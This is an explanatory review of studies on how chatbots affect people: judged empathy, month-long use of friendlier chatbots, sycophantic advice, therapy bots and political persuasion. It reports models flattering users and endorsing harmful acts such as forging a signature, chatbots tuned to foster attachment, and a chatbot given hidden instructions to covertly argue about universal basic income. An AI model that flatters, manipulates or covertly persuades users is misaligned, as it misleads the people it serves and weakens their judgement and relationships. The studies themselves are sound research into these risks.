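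Gueorguieva and colleagues then labeled each phrase in the replies with one of ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, validating a feeling or giving advice, and searched for recurring sequences. A typical AI reply paraphrases the problem and validates the person's feelings, then gives advice and information, and then alternates encouragement with more advice. This template matched 83% to 90% of the AI replies and covered most of the text in those replies. In a second sample, with newer models, it matched 60% to 83%.

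People follow the template too, but less often. Its opening part, up to the first piece of advice, matched about 90% of AI replies and 61% of human replies in the first sample. The models asked questions in at most 11% of their replies and never mentioned an experience of their own. Among the human writers, 17% mentioned one, as did 68% of the Reddit users in the second sample.

The template may explain the high ratings, but the study didn't test this. Researchers would have to vary the order and choice of tactics and see whether the ratings changed. A person who returns to the chatbot every evening may well notice that its replies follow a formula, but someone who reads a single reply can't, and neither can a judge that scores replies one at a time.

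### When readers know that AI wrote the reply

Festor and colleagues tested whether people rate the same text differently when they think AI wrote it. They chose 100 pieces of relationship advice that earlier readers had thought were written by people, though GPT-4 had written half of them. They then randomly labelled the advice as human or AI.

In the first experiment, with 641 people, the labels made no significant difference. But 288 others did not recall what the researchers had told them about the author, so the labels may have been easy to overlook. The second experiment, with 500 people, repeated the label on every page. The AI label lowered ratings of overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60 out of 5 and of emotional empathy from 3.41 to 3.08. It had no significant effect on cognitive or motivational empathy.

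Earlier studies more consistently found lower ratings for replies labeled as AI. Festor and colleagues describe one by Rubin and colleagues (2025) in which people shared an emotional experience and received a reply. Those who believed the reply came from AI saw less emotional and motivational empathy in it.

Outside experiments, people usually know whether they are talking to a chatbot, so the most realistic comparison is between human advice labelled as human and AI advice labelled as AI. The table gives the average ratings from the first experiment, though the researchers didn't test these particular differences for significance.

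| Rating, 1 to 5 | Human advice, labelled human | AI advice, labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 3.64 | 3.91 |
| Cognitive empathy | 3.58 | 3.98 |
| Emotional empathy | 3.46 | 3.23 |
| Motivational empathy | 3.96 | 4.13 |

With accurate labels, the AI advice still did better on three of the four ratings but fell behind on emotional empathy. This fits the interviews in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), where people thought chatbots could understand and help them but doubted that chatbots shared their feelings or cared.

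A judge that sees only the text can't detect the effect of labeling a reply as human or AI, because the words are the same under either label. A developer could tell the judge that the reader knows the source, but the judge would then have to predict how people react, and only human ratings could show whether the prediction was right. The problem matters most when comparing a chatbot with a person, and less when comparing two chatbots, since users know that both are AI.

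### Essays on which people preferred the model's score

When a model and a person disagree about empathy, the model isn't always wrong. *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (Hasan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) studied essays that people wrote after reading news about disasters and other harm. The writers also rated how strongly they felt six emotions, such as sympathy and tenderness, and these ratings gave an empathy score from 1 to 7. The researchers had models estimate this score from the essay alone.

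One person wrote that their heart broke for the families and children killed in a war. The essay had an empathy score of 1.0, but Meta's Llama 3 gave it 6.4. The researchers picked the 20 essays where the two scores differed most and showed both scores to three assessors, without revealing which was the model's. For 18 of the essays, at least two assessors preferred the model's score.

This is weaker evidence for automated scores than it appears. The assessors were the paper's co-authors, and essays chosen for extreme disagreement are likely to include the most careless human answers. The result therefore provides little evidence about ordinary essays.

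The two scores also measured different things. The writers reported what they felt, while the assessors judged what the essay expressed, using the same text as the model. Another writer summarised a mining disaster quite drily but had a score of 7.0. The assessors could not tell whether that person had clicked carelessly or had been deeply moved but bad at putting it into words.

A different test in the paper gives better evidence that some of the human scores were careless. Hasan and colleagues trained a small model to predict the writers' scores, first with the original data and then after replacing scores that differed from GPT-4o's by more than 3.5 points. The replacements raised the typical correlation with the unaltered human scores from 0.33 to 0.47 on only 83 new essays. This suggests that a language model can help clean up self-reports, even if it can't replace them.

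### How heard the recipients felt

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares outside ratings of written replies with the recipients' own. In 50 exchanges, one person described a difficult situation and another wrote a reply. The recipients rated how understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen they felt. Crowdworkers, three communication experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated how the reply would make the recipient feel.

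The table shows the median agreement across these six questions, measured with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Pair | Median kappa |
|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 0.60 |
| Judge and crowdworkers | 0.10 |
| Crowdworkers and recipients | 0.33 |
| Experts and recipients | 0.11 |
| Judge and recipients | not reported |

The judge agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, so it would pass a standard validation. But the experts barely agreed with the recipients, even though the question was how the recipient would feel. The judge's agreement with the recipients could still be higher than 0.11, but a judge that follows the experts this closely is unlikely to match the recipients well.

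The low figure may overstate how badly the experts did. Recipients mostly gave scores of 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, perhaps because it felt rude to mark down a stranger who had tried to help. Kappa is lowered by differences in level, so the experts could have ranked the replies in roughly the same order as the recipients and still had a low kappa. The judge's agreement with the experts may also be somewhat inflated, because its prompt contained three examples that the experts had scored. The experts were co-authors of the study, and people had written all the replies.

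The judge did worst at identifying whether the supporter had dismissed the other person's emotions, which matters for safety. Its kappa with the experts on this question, measured on another set of 50 conversations, was only 0.17, while the experts' kappas with one another ranged from 0.35 to 0.51.

In *Empathy on Demand*, Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026) had GPT-4o score 3,652 replies to someone who had received an abusive message online. Mental health professionals, members of the public and four language models, including GPT-4o itself, wrote the replies. Then 431 people imagined receiving the abusive message and rated a selection of the replies. All the AI replies in that selection came from GPT-4o.

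| Feature, 1 to 7 | Judge: AI | Judge: professionals | People: AI | People: professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective-taking | 5.86 | 2.64 | 4.95 | 4.23 |
| Emotional validation | 5.92 | 2.44 | 5.25 | 4.07 |
| Encouraging action | 6.82 | 2.74 | 5.22 | 3.61 |

Both the judge, GPT-4o, and the participants rated the AI replies above the professionals' replies, but the gap in the judge's scores was 2.5 to 4.5 times as wide, mainly because it scored the professionals much lower than the participants did. GPT-4o may have favoured its own style, and the participants saw only replies that the researchers had chosen as typical, so the two sets of averages aren't strictly comparable.

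Participants also said that the AI replies made them feel more heard and better able to cope. Bergner and colleagues call these psychological outcomes, but participants reported them immediately after reading replies to an imagined insult, and no group went without a reply, so they are closer to recipient ratings than to measured outcomes. Most research on empathetic replies also compares one rating with another and doesn't measure whether the reply helped anyone.

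In a study by Suh and colleagues, 109 office workers held 695 conversations with chatbots about personal problems, work or information they needed, and rated the empathy in their own conversations. A language model then predicted these ratings. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.37 with the users' ratings and matched them exactly, on a five-level scale, 49% of the time.

The users' comments suggest why the ratings were hard to predict. One person told the chatbot that its seven suggestions for managing several projects were overwhelming, and it apologised and offered three simpler ones. A judge might well reward the apology, but the user found the empathy superficial and said such a reply from a person would have felt invalidating. Another user, asking about leadership skills, typed "simple steps to adopt" and received advice about adopting a child.

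Users also rated conversations with at least one poor reply about 0.66 points lower overall, after the researchers accounted for differences such as the model and the topic. Some of this gap may reflect users who were already annoyed. But a judge that averages its scores over a conversation could easily understate the damage. If nine replies score 4 and one scores 2, the average is only 0.2 points lower than if all ten had scored 4.

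## Emotional conversations and flattering advice over time

People's opinion of a chatbot can change over several weeks, and so can its effect on them. Researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford gave people friendlier or colder versions of the same chatbot for a month. People found the friendlier versions more engaging, but this advantage shrank by more than half while their sadness at ending the conversations grew. At the end, their mental health was no better than that of people who had used the colder versions.

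### A month with a friendlier chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues call a chatbot relationship-seeking if it jokes, professes emotions, claims experiences of its own and acts as if it is invested in the user. They controlled this behaviour with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B as it processed text. They used five doses of the vector: −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. A dose of +1 added the full vector and produced the most relationship-seeking version, 0 left the model unmodified, and −1 subtracted the full vector and produced the coldest version.

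The main experiment enrolled 2,028 British adults, who talked to their assigned version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional topics, such as their health and relationships, or UK policy. In a second experiment, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions again roughly a month later.

The table compares people who used the relationship-seeking versions with people who used the relationship-avoiding ones. The first five outcomes are on scales from 0 to 100, and the last two are in standard deviations.

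| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Social health | +0.04 (not significant) |

In the first session, the friendlier versions were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points, because people had come to find the friendlier versions less engaging and the colder ones more engaging. End-of-week sadness rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, slightly faster with the friendlier versions. People also felt less understood as the month went on. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can want something more while liking it less.

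The evidence for growing attachment is weaker than that comparison suggests. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it may have been ordinary regret that the experience was ending. 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye, but the friendlier versions didn't significantly increase that share. The increased intention to seek AI companionship is better evidence, because the researchers asked about it before and after the month and compared randomly assigned groups.

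The researchers also found that 23% of participants liked the chatbot less over time but became sadder when the week's conversations ended. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed this pattern. The classification depended only on the direction of each person's trends, so a slight change counted as much as a large one.

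The finding of no mental health benefit is firmer. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the chatbot's friendliness on emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a very small average effect.

People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed policy. The emotional conversations probably failed to help rather than doing direct harm. People who had them were about as well off as people who had only one session, while those who discussed policy were slightly better off. This comparison is only a rough guide because people weren't randomly assigned to one experiment or the other.

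Judges' scores for relationship-seeking behaviour rose with the dose, but attachment peaked at a dose of +0.5, because the strongest dose put people off. A developer who toned down an extremely relationship-seeking model would lower its score but make its users more attached. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to score 100 models, and the median model from 2025 matched a dose of about 0.28, not far below the peak.

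### Following advice without feeling better

One conversation can change what people do. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised experiment with 2,302 people, in which British participants discussed their health, careers or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Of those who had this discussion, 75% later reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers followed up after two weeks, and the rate was still 60% for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations. The advice did not improve people's well-being.

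Ratings of the advice alone would have given a more favourable impression. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) found that people rated single replies about well-being from leading models higher than those from crowdsourced human advisers. Good advice might still have no measurable benefit if people would have done the same thing anyway, or if their problems were too big for one conversation to change.

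### The MIT and OpenAI experiment

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The team, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person a version of ChatGPT (text, neutral voice or emotionally engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked).

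On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Everyone used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison group without it, and either change could have had another cause, such as the holidays or the season.

The table shows how people's outcomes were related to their assigned conditions and the time they chose to spend. The figures are regression coefficients adjusted for each person's starting score, and positive coefficients indicate worse outcomes.

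| | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, compared with text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice, compared with text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics, compared with open choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

Participants decided how long to talk, so we can't conclude from the last row that heavy use makes people lonely and dependent. Someone whose month was going badly may have turned to the chatbot more. Adjusting for participants' loneliness at the start doesn't solve this, because it doesn't account for what happened to them afterwards.

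The first three rows come from random assignment, but they don't show only its effects either, because the researchers adjusted them for the time people spent. The conditions affected that time, which averaged 4.4 minutes a day for text, 5.6 for the neutral voice and 6.2 for the engaging voice. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore an unusually heavy user, while someone who talked to the engaging voice for six minutes was typical. If heavy users tend to be lonelier, comparing the two makes text look worse than it is. Without the adjustment, the advantage of voice would be smaller.

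Fang and colleagues also used automated classifiers, which labelled 47% of ChatGPT's text messages as empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral voice. Text messages also validated users' feelings most often and ignored their boundaries least often. Yet after the adjustment for time, text users reported more loneliness, dependence and problematic use than voice users. A developer who chose the version with the most supportive messages would have picked the one with the worst reported outcomes.

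Part of the explanation may be that text users shared more problems and asked for more support, which gave the chatbot more occasions for empathy. The chatbot also mirrored how much users disclosed, and the researchers suggest that this emotional exchange could itself have encouraged dependence. A voice can also convey warmth through tone, which labels based only on wording would miss.

Participants who felt that the chatbot recognised their distress and expressed concern socialised more with people at the end of the study, while those who felt that it shared their emotions were more dependent on it. These are only correlations, but they are a reason not to combine the two impressions into one empathy score.

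### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

Sycophancy is easier for a judge to detect than dependence. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. GPT-4o judged most of the replies, deciding whether each explicitly endorsed the user's action, implicitly endorsed it, explicitly rejected it or did none of these.

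Cheng and colleagues report in a 2025 preprint that the judge reliably matched human annotators in telling explicit endorsement from rejection, but not in identifying implied endorsement. They therefore based their main score only on explicit verdicts, which left a median of 885 of the 3,027 replies per model for general advice questions. The score provides little information about replies that help someone carry out a bad plan without commenting on it.

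The models were often sycophantic even by this narrow definition. When statements described harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the acts in 47% of their explicit verdicts. The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where the forum had blamed the poster and asked the models for a one-word verdict, so no judge was needed. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

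Cheng and colleagues studied how sycophancy affects people by having 800 participants discuss a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o. One version had instructions to treat the participant's actions as justified, and the other as unjustified. People rated the flattering version's replies 0.46 points higher for quality on a 7-point scale, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

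They also felt more in the right, by 1.03 points, and were less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour, by 0.49 points. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in conflicts where the forum had blamed the author. Flattery reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by 28% and 21%, compared with 10% in the real conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had read flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

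A judge looking for sycophancy would have flagged the version that made people less willing to apologise, but a developer relying on users' ratings would have chosen it. In the DeepMind study of manipulation, by contrast, counting cues predicted belief change poorly. Cheng's judge looked for a single behaviour that affects the outcome fairly directly, since someone who is told they did nothing wrong has less reason to apologise.

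The main problem with these experiments is that they compared the flattering chatbot with one that told people they had behaved badly, rather than with a neutral one. Some of the difference may therefore have come from criticism making people more apologetic. In the real conflicts, nobody established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers also measured intentions immediately after the conversation and didn't check whether anyone made up with the other person.

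### Three weeks of flattering advice

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives without taking the user's side. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. The outcomes differ from Cheng's, but the result makes it more likely that criticism accounted for some of Cheng's effect.

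In the longest of these experiments, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about decisions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People found the flattering chatbot more helpful than the neutral one and felt better after talking to it. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. But they were less satisfied with their real social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (an effect size of 0.20), though they spent no less time with other people.

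The researchers suggest that the flattering chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. The chatbot made people feel almost as understood as the people in their lives did, and this smaller gap in feeling understood statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction.

This is moderate evidence of a small harm. Satisfaction with social interactions was an exploratory measure, and three of the four main outcomes showed no significant difference between the flattering and neutral chatbots: how understood people felt by others, how intellectually humble they were, and how they rated themselves compared with the average person. The fourth, people's preference for asking the chatbot over other people, did differ.

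Users felt increasingly understood by the flattering chatbot over the three weeks, whereas Kirk's participants felt less understood over the month. That decline may therefore depend on the model or the style of conversation. Users may also seek out flattery. When 500 people briefly tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it seemed to understand them or was easy to talk to.

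### Why scores miss growing dependence

A judge reads what the user and the chatbot wrote, but much of what makes someone dependent happens between conversations. The user may put off a decision until they can ask the chatbot, or find an evening with friends disappointing, and a transcript shows this only if they mention it. A judge with a month of transcripts might notice that conversations had become longer or more frequent, but it couldn't tell whether the chatbot had caused the change or the user was having a hard month.

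The same reply can affect someone differently on the fifth day than on the first. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Only some versions of the chatbot had personal information about the user. Changes in how close people felt to the chatbot, and how useful and competent they found it, came more from repeated use than from personalisation. An automated judge can easily recognise a personalised reply, but it can't detect the effect of repeated use from any one reply.

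Satisfaction scores have a different weakness, because users give them just after a conversation, when they are likely to feel good. Compared with the colder versions, relationship-seeking versions of Kirk's chatbot improved people's mood in the moment by about 2.5 points out of 100 but had no lasting benefit. On the last day, people still found the relationship-seeking versions 4 points more engaging, so a developer who collected ratings every day for a month would still have preferred them.

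Falling scores would be no better as a warning, because 23% of participants liked the chatbot less but became sadder to stop using it, and their lower ratings could easily be mistaken for a healthy loss of interest. Researchers had to ask a separate question about sadness every week to find these people. Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* similarly argues for human experiments, since influence can build up with repeated use and depends on the user as well as the model.

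Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train models on preferences from single interactions, when a relationship-seeking chatbot has its greatest advantage. This training could make chatbots friendlier than users would want after a month.

Regular use doesn't always create dependence. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks after the trial the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained AI companionship predicted less human interaction and, through it, lower well-being, though this link may partly reflect who chooses to use a companion.

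### Therapy chatbots that reduced symptoms

Chatbots built for therapy have had better results, at least for depression. Many use cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and take up activities that improve their mood. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* combined ten studies with 1,301 participants and found that the chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations compared with control groups, though the benefit varied considerably between studies. In eight studies that measured anxiety, the chatbots made practically no difference.

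Woebot is one of the best-known therapy chatbots. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* describes a trial in which students used it for two weeks. Their depression fell more than that of students who received only information (effect size about 0.44), but their anxiety did not. *The Digital Mirror* cites Heinz and colleagues' one-month trial of a generative therapy chatbot in 210 patients as evidence that such systems can reduce symptoms in the short term.

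These chatbots ask users to do different things from a general chatbot. *Safety and User Experience* explains that Woebot guides people through a self-help programme in brief conversations and presents itself as a friendly ally that is neither a human nor a therapist. Users learn exercises that they can practise after the conversation ends. These exercises may be why talking to Woebot helped when a month of general emotional conversation did not, and a judge that scored only warmth would not take them into account.

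But the trials also made different comparisons. Woebot's trial compared a chatbot with written information, while Kirk's main comparison was between a warm chatbot and a cold one. An effect of 0.44 in the first and none in the second could both be right even if Woebot and Kirk's warm chatbot were equally good for people. The patients in Heinz's trial also had symptoms to reduce, whereas Kirk's participants were a cross-section of British adults, many of whom probably had less room to improve.

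Results from a more general student population were closer to Kirk's. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of Flourish, a well-being app for students. Students with the app improved on measures of loneliness and belonging relative to the control group, but the standardised effects were only 0.03 and 0.04.

Researchers have to compare a therapy chatbot directly with a general one to isolate the value of its therapeutic design. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, a pilot that assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments alone. With about 60 people in each group, the pilot could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, which is larger than the average benefit of CBT chatbots over control groups. Detecting a smaller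 advantage over ChatGPT would require a trial with several hundred people. The trial would also have to last longer than most of these trials to show whether either chatbot made people dependent.

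## Political persuasion in everyday chatbot use

Most of the experiments described so far measured real changes in people, but the researchers usually chose the topic and paid people to discuss it. Outside a study, people talk to chatbots about whatever they like, which is seldom politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much this matters by giving 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against some participants' views of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. This shifted their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 shift in other participants who had a single openly persuasive conversation.

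### Persuasion in paid conversations

There is strong evidence that chatbots can change political opinions. Hackenburg and Margetts (2025), in *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, describe a study in *Science* in which nearly 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, puts the average shift at around 10 points on a 0–100 scale, 41% to 52% more than from a single static message.

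The UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* reports that information mattered much more than tailoring the argument to the person. Telling a model to emphasise facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade, while tailoring added less than one point. The changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

A second British study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The table shows how far each group of human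 persuaders moved participants' ratings, and how many points further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowdworkers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage probably came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did as well as the coached debaters. The advantage therefore depends on people reading several hundred words about policy at a time, as the paid participants did.

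The researchers also measured how much of a £1 bonus participants donated to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence.

Chatbots don't always have this effect on donations. Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found that people judged AI advisers more convincing than human ones, but donated no more after consulting either than without advice. The results may differ because Claude was instructed to win donations, whereas Cheung's chatbots were there to advise.

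Most of the effect on attitudes wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

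### Eight weeks of covert arguments

All these figures describe what happens once a persuasive conversation takes place. To find out how often one would take place, Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and a phone app, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another chatbot could bring their preferences with them. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do weekly tasks with the service, such as planning a trip or looking up economic data, so that they would get used to it. They then randomly assigned people to three groups:

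- 1,422 people used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of UBI.
- 1,106 people used the unmodified version.
- 632 people used the unmodified version and then, in the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The hidden instructions were mild. When a conversation touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation, the chatbot was to explain what UBI is and add one or two sentences for or against it. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only if the remark fitted naturally. The team chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to many everyday questions about work and money.

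The outcome was the average of people's answers to three survey questions about UBI. The researchers also worked out how many people would have switched sides in an imaginary referendum on paying every adult $1,500 a month. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
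| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in referendum vote, percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect is barely statistically significant. The researchers had preregistered a one-sided test, which measures movement only in the direction the chatbot argued, and its p-value was 0.025. A two-sided test would give a p-value of 0.05, right at the usual threshold. Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no significant effect and no sign of one building up.

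The result rules out a large effect in these conditions, but the interval for the referendum vote extends to 3.7 points, and an effect of that size could matter in an election.

### Why the covert arguments did so little

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across UBI at least once. Before the eight weeks began, they replayed the opening messages of participants' real conversations and counted how often the chatbot brought it up. With the final instructions, tested on 100 new messages, the chatbot mentioned UBI in 30% of conversations when it favoured the policy and in 23% when it opposed it. At those rates, more than nine in ten people who had ten conversations in the first week would see at least one mention that week.

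In the first week, 29% of people with the pro-UBI chatbot and 16% of those with the anti-UBI one saw at least one mention of UBI. Over the whole period, the chatbot raised UBI in about 3.4% of conversations.

The paper doesn't explain why the replay was so far off. Perhaps its messages came from weeks when the researchers were paying people to look up economic data, and so contained unusually many openings to bring up UBI. The live service also had a filter that deleted a closing paragraph about UBI if another model judged it forced.

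After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60%. This measure counted even neutral or hedged mentions. Only 44% had a conversation in which the chatbot clearly argued its assigned side.

This lack of exposure, which Velez and colleagues emphasise, explains only part of the tenfold gap. Among people who completed the final survey, the hidden instructions raised the share who encountered an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If each of those people had moved as far as people did in the overt conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 times 0.36, or about 0.18 standard deviations. The actual effect was 0.034, less than a fifth of that. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about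 0.07 standard deviations on the people the arguments reached.

Low exposure roughly halved the effect, and something else reduced it by another factor of five. The covert encounters were certainly weaker, with a median of 54 words in sentences naming UBI, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. The covert mentions also interrupted a conversation about something else, and the covert group had less reason to pay attention to UBI than people asked to discuss it.

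Timing also favoured the overt conversation, because people answered the questions immediately after it, whereas someone in the covert group might have seen an argument weeks earlier. Among people who had a conversation with an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the survey, the covert effect was 0.099, or 0.14 after adjusting for exposure, still well below 0.36. This result is only a rough guide, because the researchers did the analysis after seeing the results and these people weren't a random selection.

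Nobody knows how much of the overt effect of 0.36 standard deviations would have lasted. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. In the study with debaters, about 14% of the AI's effect remained after ten months. If the overt effect had faded as much, only about 0.05 standard deviations would have remained. The tenfold gap is between a fresh effect and a partly faded one.

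### A similar instruction with an assigned topic

Hidden instructions may simply be a bad way to persuade people. Velez and colleagues tested this in the third week, before the UBI experiment. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account.

The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and by the final survey it was 0.03 and no longer significant. In another test before the launch, researchers assigned UBI as the topic, and DeepSeek shifted people's views on it by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude by 0.82.

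These tests make it likely that the models could persuade at least some people. But they don't isolate exposure as the cause, because the chatbot also argued harder about social media than about UBI. The social media instructions required it to make the strongest case, volunteer no drawbacks and steer the discussion back whenever the user mentioned a harm, while the UBI instructions allowed it only a sentence or two.

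The overt conversation may also have been misleading about which side is easier to argue. It moved supporters of UBI against the policy by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents towards it by 0.22. Covert arguments reversed the order, moving supporters by 0.022 and opponents by 0.057. The covert difference could easily be chance, but a plausible explanation is that the chatbot could slip in a remark for UBI more easily than one against it, and often began its criticisms by acknowledging the policy's benefits. An experiment that guarantees a conversation about the policy can't detect this kind of advantage.

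### What a more determined company could do

Some features of the experiment probably made covert persuasion easier than in ordinary life. Participants received $4 for every week in which they had at least ten conversations, which gave the chatbot more opportunities to persuade them. UBI has supporters in both parties and few people care strongly about it, so attitudes should have been easier to change than on abortion or in a presidential election. Participants also discussed economic problems more often (1.8% of conversations) than immigration (0.3%) or abortion (0.04%).

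Other features of the study made persuasion harder. Participants had used the service for only about four weeks before the arguments began, and they knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive material. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train its model to persuade.

A company could also let its chatbot be pushier. Participants each had about 18 conversations in which, according to an automated classifier, they wrote something that could have led the chatbot to raise UBI, but it did so in only 11% of them. The shortage of arguments was therefore partly due to the instruction to be discreet, and a pushier chatbot could have reached many more people.

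It would also have been easier to catch. Even with the mild instructions, people in the covert group were more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and that it felt biased (by 0.12). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (both by 0.11). The hidden instructions changed people's opinion of the chatbot more than their opinion of UBI. But the covert group didn't use the chatbot significantly less than the others did, and trusted it as much, so the commercial cost of this kind of persuasion might be small.

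It is uncertain whether bolder arguments would persuade more people. The researchers used conversations from before the experiment to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings to persuade them. The top third then had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but their attitudes changed no more than the bottom third's. The groups differed by only about one short remark per person, so this result provides little evidence about the effect of ten or twenty remarks.

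### The dispute over real-world influence

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) goes further and concludes that success in experiments has not carried over to the real world at all. Tadepalli wrote shortly before the UBI experiment appeared and relied mainly on evidence from foreign influence operations and the November 2026 US midterms.

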